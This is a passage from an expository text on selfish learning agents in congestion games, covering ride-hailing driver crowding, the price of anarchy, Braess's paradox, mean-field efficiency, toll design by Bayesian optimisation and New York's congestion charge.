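These thresholds do not depend on passengers being assigned at random. In *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games*, Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2020) have drivers queue for passengers instead. Drivers shuttle between a central region and two outer ones, and a trip from one outer region pays twice as much as a trip from the other. If their units are read as thousands, each outer region can keep 2,000 drivers busy. With up to 2,000 drivers in total, all of them serve the richer region without queueing. Between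 2,000 and 4,000, they all still serve it and the queue grows. Drivers beyond the first 4,000 serve the poorer region, which has enough drivers once the total reaches 6,000. The conditions above give the same three thresholds. With 4,000 drivers, total earnings are two thirds of what they could be, and Courcoubetis and Dimakis point out that the drivers could all gain by serving both regions and splitting the proceeds.

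With more than two zones, the equilibrium follows the Wardrop condition from road traffic, which Zhang and Nie (2021) apply to drivers in *A general spatiotemporal equilibrium model of ride-hail market*. Every zone that drivers choose has an expected return at least as high as any other zone they could have chosen. If drivers earn $w$ each at equilibrium, a zone with $D$ passengers and a fare $f$ above $w$ attracts $fD/w$ drivers, and a zone with a fare below $w$ attracts none. Passengers whose fare is below $w$ therefore get no car, however many drivers are idle elsewhere.

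Drivers who plan over several time steps also care where a trip leaves them, so crowding can occur even where demand is equal. *Routing and charging game in ride-hailing service with electric vehicles* (Zhang and Lygeros, 2023) models 500 electric ride-hailing cars in one central zone and six zones around it. Even when passengers arrived at the same rate in every zone, drivers strongly preferred the centre, which had too many cars later in the simulated period. One likely reason is that every other zone is one step from the centre.

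### An equilibrium that learning is right to find

When all 100 drivers enter the \$10 zone, each earns \$5, and a driver who deviates alone earns at most \$4.90. The policy's exploitability is therefore zero, so this outcome is not a learning error. More training or a more accurate critic would only strengthen the drivers' preference for that zone.

Shou and Di's trained drivers behaved accordingly. The score in that experiment is 0.6 times the share of requests served plus 0.4 times the share of fares that drivers keep after the platform's service charge. Without a charge, complete crowding scores $0.6 \times 0.714 + 0.4 = 0.83$, and the trained drivers also scored 0.83. (A suitable charge in the crowded zone can lead selfish drivers to spread out.)

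The hundred-driver game is also among the easiest to learn. In its infinite version, entering the \$10 zone is the best response to any distribution of drivers, so the best-response map is a contraction with $c = 0$ and repeated best response reaches the equilibrium in one round. The game is strictly monotone, because drivers who change zones always lower the pay in the zone they enter or raise it in the one they leave. Two of the main kinds of convergence guarantee therefore ensure convergence to the crowded outcome.

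The two-driver game also meets the condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem for mean-field Q-learning, which requires each equilibrium to be a global optimum or a saddle point. When both drivers enter the \$7 zone, each gets \$3.50. This is a saddle point because a driver who deviates gets only \$3, while the one who stays gets \$7. It is not a global optimum, because \$7 is more than either driver gets when both enter.

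The estimated payoffs also meet the condition once each is within 25 cents of its true value. The theorem covers only Q-learning, but it shows that learning can be guaranteed to converge and still produce a poor result. The saddle-point condition fits crowding well because it requires that nobody is worse off when the others go elsewhere.

This crowding differs from the herding that Zeng and colleagues study, although both can put everyone in one place. A driver who switches to the \$10 zone gains, but if all the drivers in the other zone switch too, average pay falls from \$5.98 to \$5. In a fully herding game, everyone would gain from such a collective switch. These drivers would prefer less crowding but accept it for the higher fare. A herd stuck at a poor equilibrium might need only a signal to move together to a better one, but these drivers have no better equilibrium to move to.

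### What the games leave out

Shou and Di assign passengers at random and at no cost, so a zone with at least as many drivers as requests serves all of them. In reality, drivers and passengers can miss each other. Zhang and Nie give the probability that a taxi driver finds a passenger during one period as

$$1 - e^{-q/y},$$

where $q$ is the number of requests in the zone and $y$ the number of idle drivers. An additional driver now still finds a few passengers whom the others would have missed, so the marginal return falls gradually instead of dropping to zero.

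This makes the loss much smaller. With the fares and numbers of the hundred-driver game, 90 drivers enter the \$10 zone at equilibrium, compared with 80 in the best split. Total fares are about \$426 instead of \$434, a loss of just under 2 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the original game. Too many drivers still choose the \$10 zone, but most of the loss in Shou and Di's example depends on near-perfect matching.

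Better matching may therefore make crowding more harmful. In *RIde-hail VEhicle Routing (RIVER) as a congestion game*, Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2022) report simulations, including one of Chicago. Hailing by app kept more of the fleet busy than hailing on the street, but it could spread empty cars less evenly. Cooperation between drivers also helped much more with app-hailing, especially when there were far too many cars.

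In *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025), a platform may send drivers to passengers far away. The long pick-up trips leave fewer drivers available, which makes the next pick-ups even longer. This leads to an equilibrium with too few free drivers, whereas drivers in Shou and Di's games are idle because too many of them chose the same zone.

Shou and Di also fix the demand in these games. The same requests appear in every training episode, and passengers do not wait, so a driver who misses the \$7 request cannot go on to serve the \$3 one. If the second passenger waited, crowding would cause a delay instead of a lost trip. In a real city, requests also vary from day to day, and drivers have to guess where they will be.

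The drivers are identical and perfectly rational, and entering either zone costs them nothing. Complete crowding depends on that last assumption. If the \$10 zone cost 50 cents more to reach than the other, eight of the 100 drivers would go to the other zone, still 12 fewer than it needs. Partial crowding therefore depends much less on the details than complete crowding does.

Real drivers also differ from one another. In *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof and Correia (2022) asked 576 drivers in the United States to choose between hypothetical situations. Higher prices in an area attracted drivers and distance put them off, as the theory would predict, but strategies varied considerably between groups. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) describes an earlier study in which new drivers said they would chase areas with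 raised prices, while experienced drivers preferred to wait where they were.

Such differences could reduce crowding. In the hundred-driver game, every passenger would be served if twenty drivers always kept to the \$4.90 zone. But those twenty would each earn \$1.35 less on average than the other 80, so the pattern would last only if they did not notice or did not mind.

Selfish drivers do not always crowd into the same zone. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan. A language model made each selfish driver's decisions solely to maximise that driver's net income. The platform paid idle drivers to move between zones, and fares rose where drivers were scarce. In some runs, only part of the fleet was selfish and the rest followed the platform's instructions.

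The selfish drivers' effect depended on how the platform chose its instructions. When it sent cars to places where it had just lost requests, selfish drivers gained mainly by taking fares from obedient ones, but when it planned from a forecast of demand, they gained by serving passengers who would otherwise have found no car. Under the forecasting policy, driver income, platform profit and the share of passengers served were each about 10 to 12 per cent higher when all drivers were selfish than when all were obedient. A selfish move helps the whole system when it takes a driver to a passenger nobody else would have served, but in Shou and Di's games the zone with the highest average pay has no such passengers left.

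## How much an equilibrium can cost

In the hundred-driver game, selfish drivers earn \$500 between them when they could earn \$598. The price of anarchy lets us compare such losses across games. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could arrange, so a value of 1 means selfish behaviour causes no loss. When a game is stated in rewards, the planner's highest total is divided by the worst equilibrium's total, so that the ratio is still at least 1. It is about 1.2 for the hundred drivers and 1.28 for the fishing fleet.

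### Two roads

The classic example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns. A wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and spends an hour on the trip.

If only a share $x$ takes the narrow road, the average trip lasts $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$ hours. This is lowest at $x = \tfrac12$, at three quarters of an hour, so the price of anarchy is $1/0.75 = 4/3$. At the optimum, half of the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium. The optimum doesn't last, because each driver on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by switching.

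Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any road network if delays increase linearly with traffic. The ratio can be higher if delays increase more steeply. If the narrow road takes $x^4$ hours, the equilibrium trip still lasts an hour, but a planner can cut the average to 0.465 hours by sending 67 per cent of drivers down the narrow road, so the ratio is 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power rises, because diverting a few drivers then removes nearly all of the delay on the narrow road.

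### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network in which an extra road makes every trip longer. Drivers go from S to B through either C or D. The roads from S to C and from D to B each take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses them. The roads from C to B and from S to D each take one hour regardless of traffic. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each trip takes $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ hours.

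Now somebody builds a road from C to D that takes no time at all:

| Route | Before the new road | One driver uses the new road | Everybody uses the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–C–B | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| S–D–B | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| S–C–D–B | – | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The first driver to take the new road saves half an hour. But each driver who takes it uses both of the congestible roads instead of one. If a share $z$ of the drivers takes the new road and the rest split evenly, the average trip lasts $1.5 + z^2/2$ hours. When a tenth of the drivers use it, the average rises by 18 seconds, while each of them saves 27 minutes compared with the old routes. The saving shrinks as others follow, but it stays positive until everybody has switched. Every route then takes two hours, so nobody gains by going back. A planner would leave the new road empty, so the price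 of anarchy is $2/1.5 = 4/3$, the maximum for linear delays.

For one agent in a fixed environment, an extra action can never lower the best achievable return, because the agent can ignore it. In a population of learners, an extra action can leave everyone worse off. If an engineer tests the new road by offering it to one agent while all the others keep their old policies, that agent's trip gets half an hour shorter. But retraining the whole population with the road available makes every trip half an hour longer than it was without the road. Removing an action can therefore help everybody, and better exploration can do harm if it helps agents find the shortcut sooner.

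Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated learners in a version with two starting points and 100 agents at each. Every agent used Q-learning, with random exploration that became rarer over 10,000 rounds. They calculated that the new road raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400, or from 1.5 to 2 per agent. (The delay formulas as printed already give 400 without the road, so the simulated network may differ from its description.)

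When all agents had the same learning rate, their total cost settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, so imperfect learners avoided part of the loss. Michailidis and colleagues call the ratio of the current expected cost to the optimum the price of learning. Unlike the price of anarchy, it can be measured at any point in training. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, the price of learning stayed about the same, but the faster group had a lasting advantage in travel time.

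They also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, with 100 commuters travelling to the centre from each of two directions. The North–South line, which opened in 2018, lowered the equilibrium cost from 9,700 to 7,349, and a hypothetical later link lowered it to 6,648. The price of anarchy was 1 in all three networks. But with unequal learning rates, the price of learning stayed above 1 for thousands of rounds, and in the third network it sometimes never reached 1. With the North–South line, commuters from the west ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium whenever those from the east learned faster.

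A price of anarchy of 1 therefore does not guarantee what learners will do or who will bear the cost. Michailidis and colleagues use the learning rate as a proxy for a commuter's money and information. The evidence for that link is indirect, so we can learn more from the simulations about how unequal learning can matter than about any actual group of commuters.

### Mean-field games with exact answers

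Roads are a special case because a driver's cost depends only on the traffic on the chosen route. In *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018) extended the ratio to infinite populations whose members move over time, using mean-field control to define the planner's cost. They calculated the ratio for linear-quadratic games, where the equilibrium cost and the planner's cost both have explicit formulas.

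In the simplest version, an agent at position $x$ chooses its velocity $\alpha$, moves with some random noise, and at each moment pays

$$\tfrac12\big[\, q\,x^2 + \bar q\,(x - s\,m)^2 + r\,\alpha^2 \,\big],$$

where $m$ is the population's average position. The first term pulls the agent towards zero, the second pulls it towards $s$ times the average, and the third is the cost of moving. The agents' random spread around the average costs the same at the equilibrium and at the optimum. All of the loss therefore comes from the path that the average takes. If the average starts at zero, it stays there in both cases and there is no loss.

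If the average starts anywhere else, the price of anarchy is 1 exactly when

$$\bar q\, s\,(1-s) = 0,$$

provided that any cost at the final time meets the same condition. Selfish agents ignore how their own movement shifts $m$ for everybody else. A small increase in $m$ changes the average of the second term at a rate of $-\bar q\, s\,(1-s)\, m$, and this is the effect that a planner would take into account. It vanishes if agents don't care about the crowd ($\bar q = 0$ or $s = 0$). It also vanishes if they want to be exactly at the average ($s = 1$), since a shift then hurts the agents on one side as much as it helps those on the other.

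Carmona and colleagues also let the average position influence everyone's movement. Selfish behaviour is then efficient only if this influence and the average position's effect on costs cancel exactly at every moment. As movement becomes more costly, the price of anarchy approaches 1, because agents and planner alike do almost nothing. With very strong control over movement, the ratio in the simple version stays above 1 in the limit unless the two effects cancel in this way.

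No upper bound like 4/3 applies to these games. In the problem An and colleagues used to test two learning speeds, the average position is 0.8 at the equilibrium and about 0.05 at the optimum. Without the noise, an agent at rest has a cost of 3.26 at the equilibrium and 0.16 at the optimum, a ratio of about 20. Adding a fixed cost of 1 for every agent would cut this ratio to 3.7 without changing anyone's behaviour, so the difference between the two costs is often a better measure.

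### Why efficiency is the exception

In *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018) measure inefficiency by the difference between the cost of an equilibrium and the cost of the planner's solution, and ask when the two are equal. The agents in their model choose how to move, subject to random noise. Each agent's cost is the cost of moving plus a term $F(x,m)$ that depends on the agent's position $x$ and the population distribution $m$.

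The answer depends on what one more agent at $x$ does to all the others. If positions are separate places, this effect is

$$E(x) = \sum_y m(y)\, \frac{\partial F(y,m)}{\partial m(x)}.$$

An equilibrium is efficient only if $E(x)$ is the same at every position at all times, because a planner would otherwise want to move agents away from the places where they do the most harm. Cardaliaguet and Rainer also prove, conversely, that if $E$ is the same everywhere for every possible population, there is an efficient equilibrium from every starting distribution. This condition does not depend on the cost of moving.

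In the simplest model of crowding, an agent's cost is the share of the population in the same place, so $F(x,m) = m(x)$. One more agent at $x$ then imposes a total cost of $m(x)$ on the others. If 60 per cent of the population is in one place and 40 per cent is in another, that cost is 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A planner who counts this cost would move agents out of the more crowded place faster than they choose to leave it. The planner's choice matches the agents' only if the population is evenly split.

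Equilibria can also be inefficient when a cost is the same at every position. Suppose everybody suffers equally from smog that depends on where the population is. No agent has a reason to move because of the smog, since one agent's move has no noticeable effect on it. The equilibrium is efficient from every starting distribution only if the smog never changes.

Games that are efficient from every start do exist. One has the cost

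$$F(x,m) = 2m(x) - \sum_z m(z)^2.$$

Each agent's cost has a term for the crowding it experiences, plus an equal term for the crowding it causes, minus an amount that is the same for everyone. The average cost is the same as in the plain crowding game, but each agent now takes into account the harm it does to others. There is no reason to expect an ordinary crowding cost to take this form, so Cardaliaguet and Rainer conclude that efficiency is rare in practice. Pradeep Dubey proved in 1986 that Nash equilibria are typically inefficient in games with finitely many players.

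Let $S$ be the squared variation in $E$ from place to place, added up over the course of the game. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that, roughly, the loss is at least proportional to $S^2$ and, under an extra convexity assumption, at most proportional to $\sqrt S$. These bounds show that variation in $E$ drives the loss, but they can't predict its size in a given application because the constants depend on the game.

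### Good and bad equilibria of the same game

So far the equilibrium has been poor because it differs from the optimum. A game can also have several equilibria, some good and others not. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum, and the price of stability compares the best one with it. When the price of stability is 1, a population could in principle do as well as the planner without anyone having to follow instructions.

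The two-state herding game of Zeng and colleagues is an example. An agent's reward is the share of the population in its state, so at the two equilibria that gather three quarters of the population in one state, the average reward is

$$\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.625.$$

At the equilibria with an even split, the average reward is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.5$. No policy can put more than three quarters of the population in one state, so a planner could achieve at most 0.625, which the best equilibrium also reaches. The price of anarchy is therefore $0.625/0.5 = 1.25$, and the price of stability is 1.

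The price of stability is 1 in the fully herding class because the best common policy is always an equilibrium. A population in this class that does badly has therefore reached the wrong equilibrium. If the game is only partly herding ($\kappa > 0$), the herding condition still implies that an agent who switches from the best common policy $\pi^*$ to another policy $\pi'$ can gain at most $\kappa\lVert \pi^* - \pi' \rVert/\rho$.

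The even split is unstable, because once one state has slightly more agents, aiming for it becomes the best response. Other poor equilibria are more stable. Suppose the second state gives a reward of only half its population share. The game still satisfies the herding condition. The average reward is 0.59 if everybody aims for the first state and 0.34 if everybody aims for the second. But when everybody aims for the second, an agent gets 0.375 there and only 0.25 in the first, so nobody leaves. Repeated best response ends at this worse equilibrium whenever fewer than a third of the agents start in the first state. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to converge to low exploitability, and both outcomes have an exploitability of zero.

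Actors usually start training by choosing each action with equal probability, which can lead them to the worse equilibrium. For example, agents might choose between an old tool, which always gives a reward of 3, and a new tool, which gives a reward of 4 times the share of agents who use it. Everyone using the old tool is an equilibrium with a reward of 3, and everyone using the new tool is an equilibrium with a reward of 4. The new tool gives the higher reward only when more than three quarters of the agents use it. At the start of training only half do, so it gives a reward of 2, and the policy gradient leads the agents to the old tool.

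Game theorists call the better equilibrium payoff-dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is safer when others' choices are uncertain, and Garrido-Merchán points out that noisy independent learners tend to select it. Once the population is there, more training doesn't move it. It would help to start from a better point, signal agents to switch together, or change the rules to remove the poor equilibrium.

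### Drivers on a wild goose chase

In one ride-hailing case, a change to the rules does this. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* describes a platform that matches each passenger with the nearest free car. Economists call the poor equilibrium, in which long pick-up trips keep drivers busy, a "Wild Goose Chase".

The number of cars must equal the rate at which drivers become available multiplied by the time each spends on one ride, including waiting and pick-up. With nearest-car matching, the time per ride can fall and then rise as this rate increases, so the same fleet size can fit several rates. If the time per ride always increased with the rate, each fleet size would fit only one.

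The model's formulas give concrete numbers for typical values: two requests per square kilometre per minute, ten-minute rides, cars at 30 kilometres per hour and passengers who give up after a minute on average. With 24 cars per square kilometre and no limit on the pick-up distance, three equilibria exist:

| Equilibrium | Per square kilometre | Pick-up time | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free cars | 2.8 free cars | 0.6 minutes | 100% |
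| Few free cars | 0.29 free cars | 1.9 minutes | 100% |
| Wild goose chase | 0.13 waiting passengers | 2.8 minutes | 94% |

With these numbers the chase loses only 6 per cent of requests. The loss has no upper limit in theory, but it becomes very large only when the area is huge, requests are very rare and passengers are extremely impatient, a combination that hardly ever occurs in practice.

In this single-region version, drivers make no choices. The bad outcome comes from the matching rule, so the proposed remedy changes that rule. The platform sets one maximum distance for matching a new passenger with a free car and another for matching a newly free car with a waiting passenger. It adjusts both to the current supply of drivers to minimise the time drivers spend waiting and driving to pick-ups. The best two distances are equal, so the platform in effect uses one radius that changes with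 supply. The time per ride then always increases with the supply rate, so there is only one equilibrium, even in a city with several regions where drivers choose where to go.

In a simulated day with 200 cars and about 14,000 requests, the adjustable radius served 87.0 per cent of requests. The best fixed radius, 3 kilometres, served 86.8 per cent, and the worst, half a kilometre, served 59.1 per cent. Results for neighbouring fixed radii fluctuate by one to two points, so the adjustable radius's lead over the best fixed one means little. The largest fixed radius, 5 kilometres, still served 85.7 per cent, so the rule had no serious chase to prevent in this simulation. Its practical benefit here is that the platform does not need to know the right radius in advance.

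### Losses without an equilibrium

Groups of language-model agents can also waste shared resources, but perhaps because they have not reached an equilibrium. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In one test, the researchers fixed the early rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last round, when A could complete six and B two.

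They then showed the agents a record of a successful request to A. In each of 24 groups, all nine agents, running Claude Haiku 5.5, chose A, so six jobs got done instead of eight. This outcome is not an equilibrium, unlike the one with a hundred drivers in the \$10 zone, because each agent has a two-thirds chance of success at A but would certainly succeed if it alone switched to B. Seven agents at A and two at B would be an equilibrium, and would complete all eight jobs that the servers can handle.

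The agents crowded because they had identical information and responded to it identically. Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without saying what the numbers were for. With two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose agents had different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose agents had the same number. The different numbers functioned as assigned roles. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often as before, but their choices no longer coincided.

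Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several people who share a resource. Either each person had their own agent, and the agents could exchange messages, or a single coordinator served everybody. The researchers tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs of unequal importance and a token budget too small for all of them. In another, four programmers wanted their code merged before a release deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The scores below are the share of the best achievable value, or for the clinic, the share of urgent patients seen on time without another patient losing out:

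| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Release queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, a shared order or booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

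These gaps can't be read as a price of anarchy, because nobody checked whether an agent could have done better for its own user by acting differently, and some clearly could have. In the token-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen, and an agent that never submits a job is not exploiting the others. The coordinator also fell well short of the optimum in that setting, so part of the loss did not come from having separate agents.

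The remedies that worked suggest that the poor results came more from missing responsibility than from conflicting interests. For the token budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the score at every group size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the release queue, a lead and a known order of priority brought both models to 97 per cent. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent.

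Being able to talk was not enough for the separate agents, though they did far worse on the token budget without a message channel (7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5). In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better without messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent).

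## Changing the payoffs so that selfish learning ends somewhere better

Making someone responsible for the shared resource helped the language-model agents, but it would not help the hundred drivers, who all head for the \$10 zone because it pays each of them best. In reward design, a planner who cannot give the drivers orders instead changes their payoffs, for example with a toll, so that their selfish choices lead to a better equilibrium.

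### One problem inside another

Shou and Di treat reward design as two nested problems. In the outer problem, a planner picks a number $\alpha$, such as the size of a toll, that changes the agents' rewards. In the inner problem, the agents learn an equilibrium policy $\pi_\alpha$ under those rewards, here by mean-field actor-critic training. The planner then gives the result a score $f$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; f(\alpha, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{where } \pi_\alpha \text{ is an equilibrium under the rewards } r_\alpha.$$

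The score can measure anything the planner cares about and need not include the agents' income. The planner must judge each $\alpha$ by the outcome after the agents adapt to it, so every candidate requires a complete training run.

In the two-driver game, Shou and Di deduct \$1.10 from the \$7 fare. Half of the remaining \$5.90 is \$2.95, so a driver who expects the other to enter the \$7 zone now prefers the \$3 request. The drivers then serve both requests and together take home \$8.90 after the deduction, instead of \$7.

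The deduction works only if the drivers take different roles. They start in different corners, so even a shared actor can send them different ways. If they started in the same corner and followed one shared policy, in equilibrium each would enter the \$7 zone with probability 0.99, and the deduction would achieve almost nothing.

### A charge for the crowded zone

In the hundred-driver game, the platform's charge depends on how crowded a zone is. If $d$ is the ratio of requests to drivers in a zone, the platform keeps a share $c$ of each fare there:

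$$c = \alpha\,(1-d) \ \text{ if } d \le 1, \qquad c = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

To serve all 70 requests, the drivers have to split so that at least 20 choose the \$4.90 zone. With the other 80 in the \$10 zone, $d = 50/80 = 0.625$ and the platform keeps $0.375\alpha$ of each fare. Nobody wants to move if both zones pay the same:

$$\frac{50}{80}\times 10 \times (1-0.375\,\alpha) = 4.90.$$

Without a charge, the left side is \$6.25. The platform therefore has to keep 21.6 per cent of each \$10 fare, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.58$.

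At $\alpha = 0.58$ the platform collects \$108 of the \$598 in fares, so the drivers keep 82 per cent. With the same weights as before, 0.6 on requests served and 0.4 on the drivers' share, the score is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.82 = 0.93$.

| $\alpha$ | Drivers in the \$10 zone | Platform's share of a \$10 fare | Requests served | Average driver income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 71.4% | \$5.00 | 0.83 |
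| 0.06 | 99 | 3% | 72.9% | \$4.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.58 | 80 | 22% | 100% | \$4.90 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 78 | 36% | 100% | \$4.10 | 0.87 |

Raising $\alpha$ beyond 0.58 takes more from the drivers without serving more passengers. When $\alpha = 1$, the \$4.90 zone attracts 22 drivers for its 20 requests, so the platform keeps 9 per cent of each fare there too.

The drivers are slightly worse off at the best charge than with no charge. Total fares rise by \$98, but the platform collects \$108, so the benefit goes to the platform and to the 20 passengers who now get a car. If the platform divided the \$108 equally among all 100 drivers, wherever they worked, each would earn \$5.98 and still have no reason to change zones. The score gives the platform no reason to do this, because it counts the drivers' share of fares, not their income.

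The result also depends on the weights. If the platform put a weight below about 0.39 on serving requests, it would do best to charge nothing.

### Finding the charge with few training runs

That calculation was possible because the game has two zones and one step. In a larger game, the planner has no formula or gradient for $f$ and can only train the drivers under a given charge and observe the score. The score is also noisy, because two training runs with the same charge can end at slightly different policies.

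Shou and Di therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that picks each trial in light of all the earlier ones. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every possible $\alpha$ an estimated score $\mu(\alpha)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\alpha)$. The model assumes that similar charges give similar scores, with a correlation of

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\alpha-\alpha')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

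between the scores at $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Close to a charge that the planner has tried, the uncertainty is small. It grows with distance from the trials.

The search next tries the $\alpha$ with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu(\alpha) + \beta\,\sigma(\alpha)$. Suppose $\beta = 2$, one charge has an estimated score of 0.89 with uncertainty 0.005, and another has 0.86 with uncertainty 0.03. Their bounds are 0.90 and 0.92, so the search tries the second charge, which has a lower estimated score but could turn out better.

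Shou and Di began with $\alpha = 0$, $\alpha = 1$ and three random values. The model's next suggestion was near 0.53, and its suggestions changed little after the sixth. The search returned $\alpha = 0.55$ with an average score of 0.90, which is 8.4 per cent above the score without a charge but below the theoretical 0.93.

Shou and Di attribute the shortfall to random choice. The calculation above sends exactly 20 drivers to the cheaper zone, but the number of trained drivers who go there varies. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If 100 drivers choose independently, each picks the cheaper zone about 17 per cent of the time in the equilibrium at $\alpha = 0.55$. They serve about 95 per cent of requests on average, and the score is 0.90. No other $\alpha$ does noticeably better under these conditions, so the search found about the best charge for drivers who cannot coordinate.

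### A toll for taxis entering central Manhattan

Shou and Di then used the same method to set a toll for taxis in New York. They simulated 12,000 yellow taxis and 5,000 green ones from 4 to 8 p.m. on weekdays, with about 100,000 requests per evening based on trip records from May 2014. The map had 337 squares, each a kilometre wide. Green taxis may not pick up passengers at the two airports or in Manhattan south of about 100th Street, so they had their own actor and critic.

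A driver who enters the centre without a passenger pays the toll. If there is a passenger, the passenger pays, and demand falls by 0.22 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the fare. The planner's score is

$$f = -\big[\,w\,P + (1-w)\,C\,\big], \qquad w = \tfrac15.$$

$P$ is the share of all taxis that are in the centre. $C$ measures extra crowding on the subway. Shou and Di assume that riders who find no taxi take the subway, and they compare the number of these riders with the subway's normal traffic in the 20 most crowded squares.

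The search settled on a toll of \$5.10. It lowered $P$ from 0.32 to 0.26, which is about 1,000 fewer taxis in the centre, and raised $C$ from 0.035 to 0.041. The score therefore changed from

$$-(0.2 \times 0.32 + 0.8 \times 0.035) = -0.092 \quad\text{to}\quad -(0.2 \times 0.26 + 0.8 \times 0.041) = -0.0848,$$

an improvement of 7.8 per cent. Shou and Di report 7.9 per cent, and the difference comes from rounding.

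Each training run took about 38 hours on one graphics processor. Testing every toll from zero to \$10 in steps of 10 cents would have taken 160 days, while five starting tolls and a dozen further trials take less than a month.

The weight $w$ matters more than the precision of the search. The table applies different weights to the same two outcomes, and adds the best toll that Shou and Di found for each weight:

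| Weight on taxis in the centre | Change in score from the \$5.10 toll | Best toll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% worse | \$0 |
| 0.1 | 1% better | \$4.20 |
| 0.2 | 8% better | \$5.10 |
| 0.6 | 16% better | about \$10, the highest allowed |

The \$5.10 toll is better than no toll only if $w$ is above $1/11$. Shou and Di chose $w = 1/5$ because $P$ and $C$ differ in size, rather than because of evidence about what New Yorkers would prefer.

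The score does not include drivers' income. Their average reward for the evening fell 5 per cent, from 79.3 to 75.2. If these figures are in dollars, as the fares are, the 17,000 drivers together lose about \$70,000 per evening. Unlike the service charge, which left fewer passengers without a taxi, the toll leaves more, because here the planner wants taxis out of the centre even when passengers are waiting there.

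Another limitation is that the simulation takes travel times from historical data. Fewer taxis cannot speed up the simulated traffic, so the benefit to other road users is an assumption. Zhang and Lygeros make the same simplification in their model of electric ride-hailing cars. They find that selfish drivers congest both the charging stations and the service zones, and conclude that the system needs intervention.

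### The toll New York actually charges

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged vehicles for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street, except on the highways along the two rivers. A car usually pays \$9 at peak times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the agency behind the toll, explains in *Taxis and For-Hire Vehicles* that companies can instead collect \$0.75 from taxi passengers and \$1.50 from Uber and Lyft passengers for each trip that touches the zone. Their cars then do not pay the \$9.

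A taxi driver who enters the zone empty to look for a passenger therefore pays nothing, but would pay \$5.10 in Shou and Di's simulation. The real charge can influence drivers only through demand, and the effect should be tiny. Adding 75 cents to a \$20 fare raises it by 3.75 per cent, which would cut demand by 0.8 per cent according to the estimate that Shou and Di use.

The choice was partly about fairness. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Will Congestion Pricing Properly Toll Taxis and Ubers* (2023), the argument for sparing drivers was that their passengers cause the congestion, and that a driver could not easily divide a daily toll among a day's passengers. When the MTA modelled several designs before the launch, taxi trips south of 60th Street fell by up to 16.8 per cent with no cap on taxi tolls and rose by 4.6 per cent with a once-a-day charge.

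The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) compares 2025 with the year before, except for vehicle entries, where the comparison is with an estimate of what traffic would have been:

| Measure | Period in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxi trips in, to or from the zone | January–September | +17.3% |
| Uber and Lyft trips in, to or from the zone | January–September | –4.5% |
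| All taxi and for-hire trips | January–September | +1.4% |
| Miles driven while looking for passengers | January–August | –1.1% |
| All vehicles entering the zone | January–October | –11% |
| Subway trips into the zone | January–September | +9% |

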